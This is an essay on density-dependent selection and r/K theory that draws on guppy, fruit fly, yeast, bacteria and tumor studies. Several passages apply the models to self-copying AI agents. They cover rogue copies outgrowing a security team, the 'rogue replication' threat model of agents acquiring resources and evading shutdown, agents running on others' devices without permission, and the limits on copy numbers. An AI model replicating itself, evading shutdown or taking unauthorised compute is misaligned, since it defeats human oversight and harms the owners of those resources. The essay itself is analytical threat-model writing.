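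MacArthur's argument that the type with the higher K wins still holds, as long as both types respond to the total number of individuals. But with the same two schedules, Slow has the higher K when crowding kills newborns, and Quick has the higher K when crowding kills at all ages. So even when selection favors a higher K, knowing this doesn't help predict whether animals will breed early or late, which is what people had wanted from the r/K scheme.

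### Guppies above and below the waterfalls

Reznick and colleagues study wild guppies in the mountain streams of Trinidad. In the lower stretches, guppies live with pike cichlids and other large fish that eat adults. Waterfalls and rapids keep those predators out of the upper stretches, where the only other fish is a killifish that eats young guppies. Downstream guppies mature earlier and put more into reproduction, and laboratory comparisons show that the difference is partly inherited. When researchers moved downstream guppies to upstream sites that had no guppies, the transplanted populations evolved the upstream life history.

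The theory of survival by age predicts that predators favor early breeding if they kill adults and later breeding if they kill the young. The guppies at first seemed to fit this prediction well. But when the researchers marked and recaptured wild guppies, they found that downstream guppies of all sizes died at higher rates, with no sign that predation was heavier on the large ones. An equal increase in the death rate at all ages lowers every type's r by the same amount, so without crowding it shouldn't favor early breeding.

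Predators that kill equally at every age can still favor early breeding if crowding mainly kills the young. Suppose that crowding kills only newborns, so that Slow wins when there are no predators. Then add predators that kill at a rate of 0.5 per year at every age. Before any losses to crowding, Quick now leaves 1.21 offspring on average and Slow only 1.10, because Slow has to survive the predators for two years before it breeds, so Quick wins. Reznick and colleagues think that something like this may have happened in Trinidad, although in 2002 they were still doing the experiments that would show how crowding affects guppies of different sizes.

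Their simulations also suggest that crowding matters. They started each simulated population with 150 fish and used growth and death rates from the wild, but left out crowding. In downstream conditions, upstream guppies died out within three years in 15 of 20 runs, compared with 4 of 20 for downstream guppies. The downstream guppies also did better in upstream conditions, where all nine of their populations passed 1,000 fish within a year, while upstream guppies averaged 320 after three years. If growth without crowding were all that mattered, the upstream life history should never have evolved, but it did in the transplant experiments. A later analysis that included crowding removed the downstream type's apparent advantage and found the two life histories equally fit, each in its own environment.

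So life-history theory did better than the r/K scheme here, but only after biologists put back crowding, which many of the early models had left out. The theory also needs far more information than the scheme did. Applying it requires knowing how survival and fecundity change with age and how crowding affects each, which is hard to measure in the wild. Different reasonable assumptions can also lead to opposite predictions. Reznick and colleagues mention one model in which a shortage of food favors later maturity and less effort on reproduction, and others in which it favors the reverse, partly because the models use different measures of fitness. The r/K scheme gave clearer predictions, but only by ignoring these details.

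### An analogy with copies of an AI agent

Quick and Slow could also stand for two lineages of self-copying AI agents, with days in place of years. Each Quick copy runs for one day, starts two new copies and shuts down. Each Slow copy spends two days earning money or looking for suitable machines, then starts three new copies and shuts down. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured such schedules in a population of AI agents, but it helps distinguish two kinds of limit that both look like a shortage of compute.

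One limit is a shortage of machines on which to start new copies. Suppose most suitable machines are already occupied, so many attempts to launch a copy fail, but copies already running keep their places. The limit then affects only new copies, much like newborn mortality. If both lineages' attempts fail equally often, the lineage with the higher R0 wins, which here is Slow.

A shortage of money can also limit the population. Suppose there are plenty of machines to rent, but copies compete for the same paid work. As their number grows, each earns less and is more likely to run out of funds on any given day. If this risk rises equally for every copy, however long it has been running, it resembles an added death rate at all ages. Quick then wins, because each of its copies has to stay solvent for only one day before it reproduces.

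Small differences in a real case could change which ages a shortage affects most. If older copies had savings, a fall in earnings would mostly shut down new copies, so a shortage of money would act more like newborn deaths. If new arrivals could push running copies off their machines, a shortage of places would become a danger at every age. A copy might also keep running and launching others after it first reproduces. It would then have births at many ages, and the Euler–Lotka equation would need a term for each age.

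The ages at which copies stop would be better evidence of which kind of limit was at work than the total number of copies, which levels off in both cases. If most failures came in the first minutes after launch, that would suggest a shortage of places. If the daily risk of failure rose by the same amount for new and old copies, that would suggest a limit that acts at all ages.

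## When crowding favors competitive ability

Quick and Slow bred at different ages, but an individual of either type added equally to crowding. Early models of density-dependent selection made the same assumption. Roughgarden's 1971 model is a generation-by-generation version of the logistic equation in which each type has its own r and K. Crowding depends only on the total population, so a neighbor of another type harms an individual as much as one of its own type does.

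In the model, genes for high r and genes for high K can coexist indefinitely in a moderately harsh seasonal environment. In a constant environment, the type with the highest K wins, as MacArthur argued. Mallet adds that selection can't lower the size at which a population settles in models of this kind, which count only total numbers. Both results require each individual to burden its neighbors equally, whatever its type. If individuals of one type impose a greater burden than those of another, the type with the lower K can win, which can shrink the population.

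### Unequal burdens

The usual way to describe unequal burdens is with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. They extend the logistic equation to two types. For types A and B, growth per individual is

A: r_A × (1 − (N_A + α_AB N_B)/K_A)

B: r_B × (1 − (N_B + α_BA N_A)/K_B)

N_A and N_B are the numbers of each type. The coefficient α_AB measures how much adding one B slows A's growth, relative to adding one A. If α_AB is 2, adding one B slows A's growth as much as adding two A's. If both coefficients are 1, only the total number matters, as in Roughgarden's model.

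In a new example, type A has a K of 1,000 and type B has a K of 600. Each A slows B's growth half as much as another B would, so α_BA is 0.5. Each B slows A's growth twice as much as another A would, so α_AB is 2. Both types have an r of 0.6 per day.

When a few B arrive among 1,000 A, they are crowded as much as they would be by 500 B. This is below their limit of 600, so they multiply at 0.10 per day. A declines as B grows. Partway through, there might be 500 A shrinking at 0.06 per day and 300 B growing at 0.05. B ends up alone at 600. A can't come back, because a few A among 600 B are crowded as much as they would be by 1,200 A. That is over their limit of 1,000, so they shrink at 0.12 per day. Selection has replaced the type with the higher K, and the population has fallen by 40%.

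The competition coefficients matter as much as the carrying capacities. In the table, K stays at 1,000 for A and 600 for B, and only the burdens change.

| Burden of one A on B (another B = 1) | Burden of one B on A (another A = 1) | Can B invade A? | Can A invade B? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes | A alone, at 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Yes | No | B alone, at 600 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 800 A and 200 B together |
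| 1 | 2 | No | No | Whichever type is established first |

When burdens are equal, we can predict the winner from how many of each type the place would hold if that type lived there alone. In *Density-Dependent Selection*, Travis, Bassar and colleagues (2023) warn that this shortcut fails when burdens are unequal, and that the only way to find the winner is then to check whether each type can invade the other. They think unequal burdens may be very common.

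In these examples, the growth rates, r, affect how fast the winner takes over but not which competitor wins. Mallet notes that this has long puzzled biologists, partly because equations written with K don't show that K itself depends on r. Even so, a high r doesn't guarantee success. In one of Mallet's examples, the winner has both the lower growth rate (0.03 against 0.05) and the lower carrying capacity (50 against 100), and the population halves.

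One possible explanation for why B wins is that each B eats as much as two A. The total demand for food is then N_A + 2N_B. A stops growing when demand reaches 1,000, but B can keep growing until demand reaches 1,200, which takes only 600 B. So B has the higher carrying capacity when measured by demand, and the lower one only when measured by number of individuals. K for AI agents likewise depends on whether we measure compute or count copies. If each B were an agent that used twice as much compute as an A but could stay solvent at a higher rental price, the number of copies would fall as B replaced A, even though B had won by coping better with scarcity.

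### Harming rivals and tolerating them

Competitive ability has two parts that can evolve separately, the ability to hinder others and the ability to tolerate crowding. Green gives an example in which one gene affects both. The gene has two variants, x and y, and every individual carries two copies. When everyone is yy, the population settles at 200. Whatever the mix of genes, an xx individual can still replace itself in a population 50 larger than a yy individual can, and xy individuals are halfway between. But carriers of x also hinder everyone more. As x goes from absent to universal, the largest population in which each type can replace itself falls by 100.

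The first xy individuals have a limit of 225, and the population is only 200, so x spreads. Once every individual is xx, the population settles at 150. The limit for yy would then be 100, so y can't return.

Green suggests that large bodies could have this combination of effects if bigger animals coped better with competition but also took more from others. Species in many animal groups have tended to become larger over evolutionary time, a pattern known as Cope's rule. If a place supports fewer large animals than small ones, evolution has often lowered K. Green also mentions a study of roe deer in which very dominant males kept the population below the level the food supply could have supported.

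Crowding doesn't always reduce numbers in this way. In *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae* (Dey, Bose and Joshi, 2012), fruit flies bred in crowded vials became better competitors and also maintained larger populations.

In 1974 the ecologist D. E. Gill proposed adding α-selection, named after the competition coefficients, to r- and K-selection. In α-selection, a type can be favored for the burden it places on its rivals. According to Green, Gill was mainly concerned with competition between species, but the example of x and y shows that the effect also matters within a species.

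Harming others does little to help a new type get established. Suppose a population has settled at 1,000, and a mutant appears that suppresses everyone's growth twice as much as the original type does, including the growth of its own kind. The mutant gains no advantage, because the two types grow at the same rate whatever the mix. If it took over by chance, the population would fall to 500.

The harm benefits the mutant only if it spares the mutant's own kind, as a toxin does when its maker is immune. Suppose each mutant still burdens other mutants by the normal amount but burdens the original type twice as much. The mutants' advantage in growth rate is then 0.6 × (number of mutants)/1,000, which is 0.006 per day when there are ten mutants and 0.18 when there are 300. If making the toxin lowered their growth rate by 0.03 per day, their share of the population would shrink whenever there were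 fewer than 50 of them and grow whenever there were more.

A mutant that tolerates crowding better doesn't have this problem. If its limit is 1,100 instead of 1,000, its population grows at about 0.055 per day, starting from the first copy. Tolerance also keeps its value when there are many rival types, because only the type that has it benefits. Driving down one rival, by contrast, frees up resources for all the remaining types, including those that did none of the harm.

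### Using a resource up and blocking access to it

Ecologists distinguish exploitation, in which individuals affect each other only by using up something they all need, from interference, in which they fight, poison or shut out their rivals. The Lotka–Volterra competition coefficient, α, doesn't separate the two. An α of 2 could describe an animal that eats twice as much or one that chases others away from food.

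Exploitation and interference often happen at once. Gilpin (1974), in *Intraspecific Competition between Drosophila Larvae in Serial Transfer Systems*, found that fruit fly larvae had a dominance hierarchy that depended on age or size, and concluded that exploitation alone couldn't explain their competition. Gilpin called exploitation a K strategy and interference an α strategy.

The nest-box model that Mallet uses to derive the logistic equation is a convenient way to compare them. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, each with room for one female. A female stays in her box and produces 0.5 daughters a year. Each daughter flies to a random box and survives only if it is empty. Females die at a rate of 0.1 per year. The population holds steady when a fifth of the boxes are empty, because each female then has 0.1 surviving daughters a year, which balances deaths. K is therefore 800 females, which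 is less than the number of boxes.

Another type of bird, the usurper, has daughters that can evict ordinary females but not each other. Usurpers die at the same rate as ordinary birds but produce only 0.3 daughters a year. On their own they would fill 667 boxes, so they have both a lower r and a lower K than ordinary birds. But when they first arrive, they can take any box, so their number grows at 0.2 per year.

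Once the usurpers hold 667 boxes, an ordinary female has about 0.17 surviving daughters a year. Each year she still has a 0.1 risk of dying, plus a 0.2 risk of eviction, so ordinary birds die out. If each usurper female produced only 0.2 daughters a year, usurpers on their own would leave half the boxes empty. Ordinary birds could then fill empty boxes faster than they lost occupied ones, and the two types would coexist.

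Competition for places can also leave population size unchanged. Travis and colleagues give the examples of animals competing for a fixed number of breeding sites and males competing for mates. Selection can keep producing better competitors even though the same number of individuals breed. Bertram and Masel's (2019) *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness* therefore treats competitive ability as a separate trait, alongside fecundity and mortality.

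### The R* rule

When types compete only by using up a single shared resource, MacArthur's argument about food applies, and the type that can get by on the least displaces the others. Ecologists use R* for the lowest supply on which a type can maintain its numbers. They associate the rule with David Tilman, who set it out in 1982.

The rule follows from a model of consumers and their food, which Travis and colleagues use in a slightly different notation. Let R be the amount of food and C the number of consumers. The food regrows logistically at a rate g, up to a maximum of M. Each consumer eats a fraction a of the available food per day, turns each unit it eats into e offspring, and dies at a rate m. Then

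dR/dt = gR(1 − R/M) − aRC

dC/dt = eaRC − mC

The consumers hold their numbers when births equal deaths, which means that eaR = m. The break-even level is therefore

R* = m/(ea)

Consumers multiply and eat the food down when it is above R*, and they die off and the food recovers when it is below. A population left alone therefore brings the food to its own R*. Any type with a lower R* can still grow at that level, and it reduces the food further until the original type can no longer replace itself.

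The five types in the table eat the same food, which regrows at a rate of 1 per day, up to a maximum of 1,000 units. The last column comes from setting dR/dt to zero, which gives C = (g/a)(1 − R*/M).

| Type | Feeding rate, a | Offspring per unit of food, e | Death rate, m | r when food is at its maximum | R* | Number when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 500 | 500 |
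| Converter | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 250 | 750 |
| Finder | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 250 | 375 |
| Waster | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 200 | 160 |
| High-upkeep | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 667 | 111 |

Converter and Finder both displace Ancestor, but Converter raises the population to 750 by getting more offspring from its food, while Finder lowers it to 375 by collecting food faster. Neither can displace the other, because they have the same R*. Travis and colleagues describe the same contrast between a mutant that uses resources more efficiently and one that is better at finding them. In their model, only a change in the feeding rate can raise r while lowering K.

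Waster displaces all the others, including Converter, although it gets only a quarter as many offspring from each unit of food. When a few Wasters arrive among 750 Converters, there are 250 units of food, and Waster grows at 0.025 per day. It then eats the food down to 200 units, and at that level Converter shrinks by 0.02 per day. The population falls from 750 to 160.

Fast growth isn't enough either. High-upkeep grows twice as fast as Ancestor when food is plentiful, but it also dies four times as fast, so it needs 667 units of food to hold its numbers, and Ancestor leaves only 500. Exploitation therefore rewards speed and efficiency only if they help a population persist on the food its competitors leave.

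Finder and Waster reduce the population partly because the food in this model regrows from whatever the consumers leave. Like a fish stock, it regrows fastest at half its maximum, so a type that eats it further below that level has less to eat in the long run. If 100 units arrived every day regardless of how much was left, and a tenth of the uneaten food spoiled each day, each type's R* would stay the same and Waster would still win. But Finder would raise the population from Ancestor's 100 to 150, while Waster would still cut Converter's 300 to 80. Processor time is more like food that arrives every day, because leaving a processor idle today doesn't create more processor time tomorrow. A lineage of AI agents that got better at finding spare compute wouldn't shrink the supply, but one that wasted compute could still reduce the number of copies.

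The R\* rule has a lot of experimental support, but nearly all of it comes from bacteria and plankton, according to "The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem" (Ju and DeAngelis, 2008). These organisms come close to meeting the model's assumptions when they live in a well-stirred flask with one scarce nutrient. The rule might also help control pests. Tilman (1999) suggests that if many species compete for a single resource, introducing a desirable species that competes better for it should in theory be enough to control a pest. This was one of several possible methods he listed that nobody had yet tested.

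### Fast users and thrifty users

Microbes often face a trade-off between growth rate and yield, which is the number of new cells produced from each unit of food. Yeast cells, for example, can ferment sugar or respire it. Respiration releases more than ten times as much energy from each sugar molecule, but fermentation can supply energy faster.

Suppose a flask contains 1,000 units of sugar. A thrifty cell needs one unit to make a new cell, and its numbers double every two hours. A fast cell needs two units, and its numbers double every hour. One thrifty cell alone in the flask would have about 1,000 descendants when the sugar ran out after 20 hours. One fast cell alone would have about 500 when the sugar ran out after nine hours.

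If one cell of each kind starts in the same flask, the sugar also runs out after about nine hours, and by then there are 490 fast cells and 22 thrifty ones. The thrifty cells use less sugar for each new cell, but the fast cells eat what they save. If all the cells were thrifty, together they would produce nearly twice as many descendants, but in a shared flask any single cell leaves more descendants by being fast.

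The result changes if each cell has its own supply. Suppose an experimenter starts many flasks with one cell each, mixes their contents after a day, and starts new flasks with single cells from the mixture. Each thrifty founder now leaves about twice as many descendants as a fast one, so thrifty cells take over. But if the experimenter mixed the flasks after only nine hours, a thrifty founder would have only about 23 descendants, and fast cells would win again.

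Even a little sharing can undo the advantage of thrift. If each flask starts with two cells drawn at random from an equal mixture of thrifty and fast cells, a thrifty founder leaves about 260 descendants on average and a fast one about 370. Copies of an AI agent that all drew on one account would be like cells sharing a flask. If each copy had its own budget, a thrifty one could keep what it saved.

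### When competitive ability pays

Crowding can reward competitive ability, fast growth or thrift, depending on how the limit works.

| Condition | What selection favors |
|---|---|
| Numbers stay near the limit and everyone depends on one steadily supplied resource | The lowest R*, even if growth is slower when the resource is plentiful |
| Individuals can seize places or resources from each other | Ability to take and hold them, even if r and K are lower |
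| A type can harm rivals without harming its own kind | Harming rivals, once the type is common enough to cover the cost |
| Disasters keep numbers far below the limit | Fast growth |
| A shared resource arrives in bursts and soon runs out | Fast growth, even if it is wasteful |
| Each lineage has its own supply and enough time to use it | Thrift |
| Types depend on different resources | Often no single winner |
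| Predators or disease hold numbers down | Ability to keep growing despite them |

A rule similar to the R* rule applies to predators. Travis and colleagues write that when predators limit a population, the fittest type is the one that can persist with the most predators. Suppose one type has an r of 1.0 per day and each predator adds 0.01 to its death rate, so it can persist with up to 100 predators. Another type has an r of only 0.6, but each predator adds 0.004 to its death rate, so it can persist with up to 150. If the predators multiply when they have more to eat, the second type will support enough of them to wipe out the first.

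When predators keep two types of prey too scarce to run short of food, neither type gains anything by being better at competing for it. A security team that expanded as it found more rogue AI copies would have a similar effect. It would favor the lineage that could keep growing against a larger team than the other lineages could, even if its copies used compute inefficiently.

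## Do fast growth and success in crowds trade off?

Crowding changes which type wins only if no type has both the highest r and the highest K. Type A grew faster than type B below a total of 286 and slower above it, because A had the higher r and B the higher K. Suppose a type C arrives with an r of 1.2 per day and a K of 1,200, both higher than theirs. C outgrows A and B at every density where they can grow, so it takes over whether the place is nearly empty, full or hit by a catastrophe every week. The argument about r- and K-selection therefore needs a trade-off between r and K, meaning that improving one worsens the other. Biologists have been testing for such a trade-off since the late 1970s, and their results disagree.

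### Fruit flies kept sparse or crowded

In 1981 Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala reported an experiment on six populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from the same source. They kept three populations at 50 adults and let the other three stay at their limit of about 1,000. After eight generations they measured how fast each population grew at high and low densities. The populations that had been kept crowded grew faster than the others at high density but slower at low density, the same trade-off as between A and B.

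A population of 50 is small enough for harmful genes to become common by chance, which might explain why the sparse flies did badly in crowds, but not why they did better than the others at low density. Mueller, Guo and Ayala strengthened the case for a trade-off in 1991 by taking flies from populations that had been sparse for nearly 200 generations and putting them in crowded cultures. Within 25 generations, the transferred flies outgrew the controls at high density but grew more slowly than the controls at low density.

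However, in the 1981 paper Mueller and Ayala also tested 25 more populations, each carrying two identical copies of a chromosome taken from wild flies, and found no trade-off among them. A fly with two identical copies suffers the full effect of any harmful gene on that chromosome, so some of these populations were probably less healthy than others at every density, which can hide a trade-off.

Mueller (1990), in *Density-dependent natural selection does not increase efficiency*, examined what had changed in the original flies after a little over six years. Flies from the crowded populations needed at least as much food as those from the sparse ones, although MacArthur and Wilson had expected crowding to favor individuals that needed less. When Mueller gave single larvae small amounts of yeast, 84 of 150 from the sparse populations survived, compared with 28 of 150 from the crowded ones.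 Larvae from the crowded populations fed faster, which helped them take food from rivals but may have wasted some of it.

They were also less likely to pupate on the surface of the food, which is dangerous when the food is wet and soft. In the vials where Mueller left excess yeast, 24 of 26 pupae on the surface died, compared with 12 of 68 on the sides. So part of their apparently high K came from pupating in safer places.

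Dey and colleagues found a different set of changes in another species, *Drosophila ananassae*. Larvae in four of their populations had grown up for 69 generations at over thirty times the density of larvae in four control populations. From these eight populations they started 64 small ones and counted the flies for 25 generations without controlling their density. The crowding-adapted populations averaged 56 flies, compared with 44 for the controls, and died out less often.

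The evidence that these flies' populations grew more slowly as a result is weaker. By one estimate, r was about 12% higher in the controls, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than 20%. When Dey and colleagues directly compared growth in populations of 30 or fewer, they found no significant difference.

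The traits that changed in *D. ananassae* also differed from those in Pianka's K column. The larvae developed faster at every density, and the adults laid about as many eggs as the controls. Feeding rate, which had risen in *D. melanogaster*, stayed the same. Larvae traveled further while foraging, pupated higher up and tolerated more ammonia, a waste product that builds up in crowded food. They may also have needed less food to pupate. The clearest trade-off was in survival, since the crowding-adapted larvae were more likely than controls to reach adulthood at high density but less likely to at low density.

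Flies can even become better at growing in crowds without having lived in them. Dey and colleagues describe populations of *D. melanogaster* that researchers had selected for rapid development while keeping density the same. These flies became smaller, laid fewer eggs and competed worse, yet their populations grew faster at high density than their ancestors' did. A biologist who found such a population in the wild might wrongly conclude that it had evolved in crowded conditions.

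More recent work infers the trade-off from genetic data instead of measuring growth. *Pervasive fitness trade-offs revealed by rapid adaptation to shifting population densities* (2024) tracked genetic changes over time in large, diverse populations of *D. melanogaster* and found widespread trade-offs. Chance and inbreeding are less likely to explain the pattern in large populations, so the evidence is good, at least in this species.

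### Bacteria, protozoa and tumor cells

The evidence from microbes was less favorable. Leo Luckinbill applied r- and K-selection to the bacterium *E. coli* in 1978 and to protozoa in 1979. Mueller says the bacterial results contradict those from fruit flies. According to Bradshaw and Holzapfel, both experiments fit theories about the life stage at which individuals die, or about hedging against bad conditions, better than they fit a theory of density alone.

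*An Experimental Analysis of a Life History Theory* (Luckinbill 1984) describes a longer test, again with bacteria. Populations lived under either density-dependent or density-independent controls for up to 400 generations. Luckinbill then made r-adapted and K-adapted strains compete in pairs. Both had adapted without specializing, because both regimes had selected for growth. The predicted differences in growth rate, final density, cell size and efficiency didn't appear.

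This may be because bacteria that share one batch of food do best by dividing quickly before it runs out, as the fast cells did when they competed with the thrifty ones.

Luckinbill also found that the same bacteria could survive up to seven weeks of starvation at high density. *E. coli* can switch between growing fast when there is food and enduring when there isn't, so a trade-off between the two matters less to it than to an organism that has to specialize.

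Human tumor cells behaved more like the flies. In *Variation in the life history strategy underlies functional diversity of tumors*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) grew descendants of a single cell from the HeLa line, keeping some sparse for about 200 generations and others crowded for about 130. When the two kinds were mixed, each outcompeted the other at the density at which it had evolved.

The sparse-adapted cells divided faster, but many more of them died in a crowd. When Li and colleagues grew both kinds in a gel, the sparse-adapted cells formed more colonies in the first week, but by day 21 the crowd-adapted colonies were larger, averaging 0.46 millimeters across compared with 0.31. Much of the difference seems to arise because the crowd-adapted cells had partly lost a signal that makes crowded cells stop dividing or die.

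### Great tits and mosquitoes

Laboratory selection shows what can evolve, but wild populations also face weather, predators and changing food. In 2016 Bernt-Erik Sæther and colleagues reported that, in a Dutch population of great tits, a small songbird, selection favored females that laid many eggs in years when there were few birds, and females that laid fewer eggs in years when there were many. The females with the highest fitness when birds were few also lost the most fitness as the population grew.

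This is close to the evidence the r/K argument requires, and it comes from a natural population. But because the number of birds kept changing, selection pushed clutch size up in some years and down in others. The average stayed about the same, and the population did not become one of either fast breeders or strong competitors. The study was also observational, so other conditions that varied with the number of birds could have contributed.

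By contrast, pitcher-plant mosquitoes showed no measurable trade-off. Across the species' range, from the crowded Gulf Coast to the sparse populations of Manitoba, the number of larvae per unit of food varies twentyfold. Bradshaw and Holzapfel collected mosquitoes from 12 places between Florida and Ontario and raised larvae from each in the same laboratory conditions, with 10, 20, 40 or 60 to a leaf. Growth rates fell as density rose, but by about as much for mosquitoes from crowded places as for those from sparse ones. A population's growth rate at low density also did not predict its growth rate at high density. If crowding in the south shaped these mosquitoes, it changed how well they compete with each other, without measurably lowering r.

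### Yeast in nine environments

Most of these experiments compared a few populations in one or two environments. Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r*, analyzed data on more than 7,000 strains of yeast, each grown on nine media. Another team had created the strains by crossing a North American strain with a West African one, and had estimated the number of cells in each colony every 20 minutes for three days. Wei and Zhang fitted a logistic curve to each colony's growth to estimate r and K for every strain in every environment.

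Strains with a higher r tended to have a higher K on media with added salt, caffeine or the sugar galactose, but a lower K on the other six media, which contained allantoin, glycine, isoleucine, hydroxyurea, phleomycin or rapamycin. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to −0.52, on a scale from 1 (r and K always rise together) to −1 (one always falls as the other rises). The strains were the same on every medium, so the environment must have changed the relationship.

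The average growth rate explained the difference, not the kind of stress. In environments where yeast grew slowly, r and K tended to rise together, and where it grew quickly they tended to trade off. One genetic difference affected r and K in the same direction on salt and galactose but in opposite directions on rapamycin, allantoin and isoleucine.

Wei and Zhang's explanation involves two costs. A cell uses energy just to stay alive, and a slow-growing cell pays for more hours of upkeep before it divides. Growing faster saves upkeep. But fast growth also extracts less energy from each unit of food, as when yeast ferments sugar instead of respiring it. If a is the hourly cost of upkeep, b the cost of building a new cell and f(r) the fraction of the food's energy that the cell captures, then the food it uses per generation is

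C = (0.69a/r + b)/f(r)

The term 0.69/r is the cell's doubling time. Wei and Zhang set a at 0.01 and b at 1, because an hour of upkeep in yeast uses about 1% as much energy as building a cell. They assumed f(r) = 1 − (r/0.5)³, so efficiency falls slowly at first and then steeply as r rises. The values in the last column of the table are for a fixed food supply and cells that grow at their maximum rate until the food runs out.

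| Growth rate, r, per hour | Hours to double | Fraction of energy captured | Food used per cell per generation, C | Final population, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34.7 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 94% |
| 0.13 | 5.3 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 97% |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 82% |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.49 | 2.08 | 51% |

A strain whose r rises from 0.02 to 0.13 per hour also gains K, but one whose r doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 loses nearly half its K. In the real data, K rose with r up to about 0.11 per hour and fell above that rate in most of the nine environments. Two biologists studying the same yeast on the same medium could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one picked slow strains and the other fast ones.

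K in this study is the size a colony reaches, not how well a strain competes for food. As the Waster example showed, a type can outcompete its rivals and leave a smaller population. The yeast results therefore concern a trade-off between growth and yield, while the fly and tumor experiments also tested for a trade-off between growth and success in a crowd. A lineage could face one of these trade-offs without the other.

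### RNA with an unlimited supply

In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues published an experiment that took r-selection close to its limit. They began with the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, this RNA has to enter a cell and encode the virus's outer coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. They put it in a test tube with the finished enzyme and plenty of RNA building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times, gradually shortening the wait to five minutes.

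Shorter molecules take less time to copy, so they left more copies in each sample. By the last transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. At a constant pace, the enzyme would copy a molecule that short in about a sixth of the original time. The shortened RNA could no longer infect bacteria because it had lost the instructions for making a virus.

Losing the RNA did no harm in the tube, because the experimenters supplied everything it used to provide. In a bacterium, or in a tube without the enzyme, the shortened molecules would have left no descendants. Unlimited supply favored speed over self-sufficiency, and losing self-sufficiency is different from doing worse in a crowd.

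### When everything can improve at once

A trade-off can also vanish for a more general reason than the one in the yeast model. A badly adapted type has many possible changes that would improve its growth in both sparse and crowded conditions. Those changes spread at any density, so selection uses them up, while changes that make growth worse in both conditions disappear. After long enough in the same environment, most of the changes that remain help in one condition and hurt in the other, so a trade-off is easier to see in a type that is already well adapted.

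In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, twelve populations of *E. coli* evolved on a constant, low-glucose medium. Wei and Zhang recount that both r and K rose quickly in the first 2,000 generations. Over the next 18,000, r continued to rise slowly while K stopped rising and, in some populations, fell, so a study of only the early generations would have found no trade-off.

The same thing can happen when an environment is new. Reding-Roman and colleagues (2017) exposed *E. coli* to the antibiotic doxycycline, and the bacteria evolved a higher r, a higher K and a better ability to pump out the drug. They kept these gains after the drug was gone. But they also took longer to start growing and had lost genes that protect against stress, drawbacks that an experiment measuring only r and K can miss.

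Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested beneficial mutations from the first generations of Lenski's experiment, when improvement was easy. They found that the advantage of even these mutations often depended on how common the mutants were relative to other types. This effect is separate from density dependence, but it is another reason not to treat a mutation as simply better.

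AI systems are still improving quickly, so they may resemble the early generations of Lenski's bacteria more than the later ones. A new model can be cheaper to run and more capable than an old one, just as type C was better than A and B at everything. If such a model spread among self-copying agents, we could infer little about whether compute was scarce, because the model would have spread either way.

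The trade-off could still return among agents that use the new model. Suppose one variant of C has an r of 1.5 and a K of 1,100, and another has an r of 1.1 and a K of 1,500. Both outgrow A and B at every density where those types can grow. But the first variant grows faster than the second only when the total population is below about 635, so there is still a crossover after the general improvement, though at a different density.

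How much this matters depends on how fast copies multiply compared with how often better models arrive. If copies doubled every three days and a better model came every three months, the population could double thirty times between models, enough to turn one copy into a billion. It would almost certainly hit a limit long before the next model arrived. For most of those three months, selection would act on differences among agents with similar abilities, which is where a trade-off between fast copying and success in a crowd would be most likely to show. An agent might also avoid part of the trade-off by changing its behavior with conditions, as *E. coli* does. It could copy itself quickly while compute is cheap and use less when compute becomes expensive.

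## What limits the number of AI copies

How soon a population of AI agents would become crowded depends on its carrying capacity, K. A copy needs hardware to run on. It may also need money to pay for the hardware, paid work to earn the money, and help from people. Each need limits the number of copies, and the population can't grow past the lowest limit.

K also depends on how quickly copies are lost. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts that the AI evaluation organization METR introduced a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, which concerned agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Acquiring resources raises the limit on the number of copies, and evading shutdown lowers their death rate.

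### Four limits and the smallest of them

Suppose customers will pay a total of $1 million a day for work that AI agents can do, and each copy costs $50 a day to run. That would cover the cost of running 20,000 copies. But if only 8,000 machines can run the agent, and each can run only one copy, there can be no more than 8,000 copies.

Cash can limit the number of copies even when there is plenty of work, because a copy may have to pay for its hardware before its customers pay. If customers pay after 30 days, each copy needs $1,500 to cover its hardware until then, so a lineage with $15 million can support 10,000 copies. Human help is also a limit if each copy needs someone for two minutes a day, perhaps to pass an identity check or approve a payment. At that rate, 500 hours of help a day would support 15,000 copies.

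| Limit | Amount available | Needed per copy | Copies it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8,000 machines | 1 machine | 8,000 |
| Cash | $15 million | $1,500 | 10,000 |
| Paid work | $1 million a day | $50 a day | 20,000 |
| Human help | 500 hours a day | 2 minutes a day | 15,000 |

Liebig's law of the minimum is a similar rule in farming. Extra nitrogen doesn't help a crop that is short of phosphorus. In the same way, doubling or halving the paid work in this example would leave the limit at 8,000 copies, since even half the work, $500,000 a day, supports 10,000. A law that kept AI agents out of half their jobs wouldn't change their number unless the 8,000 limit had first risen above 10,000.

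Some agents would not face all four limits. An agent that runs on other people's devices without permission pays no rent, so it may not need money or work. An agent that rents its model needs money but very little hardware of its own.

The limits also affect each other through prices. If 8,000 copies share $1 million of work a day, each earns $125 a day and costs $50 to run. Anyone who could rent another machine would profit from it, so rents rise. If no more machines are available, the cost of running a copy rises to $125, and at that price the work also supports exactly 8,000 copies. If higher rents draw in machines from other uses, the number of copies grows. For example, if each extra dollar of daily rent brings in another 80 machines and the agents can borrow whatever cash they need, the cost of running a copy settles at about $90 a day, with about 11,200 copies.

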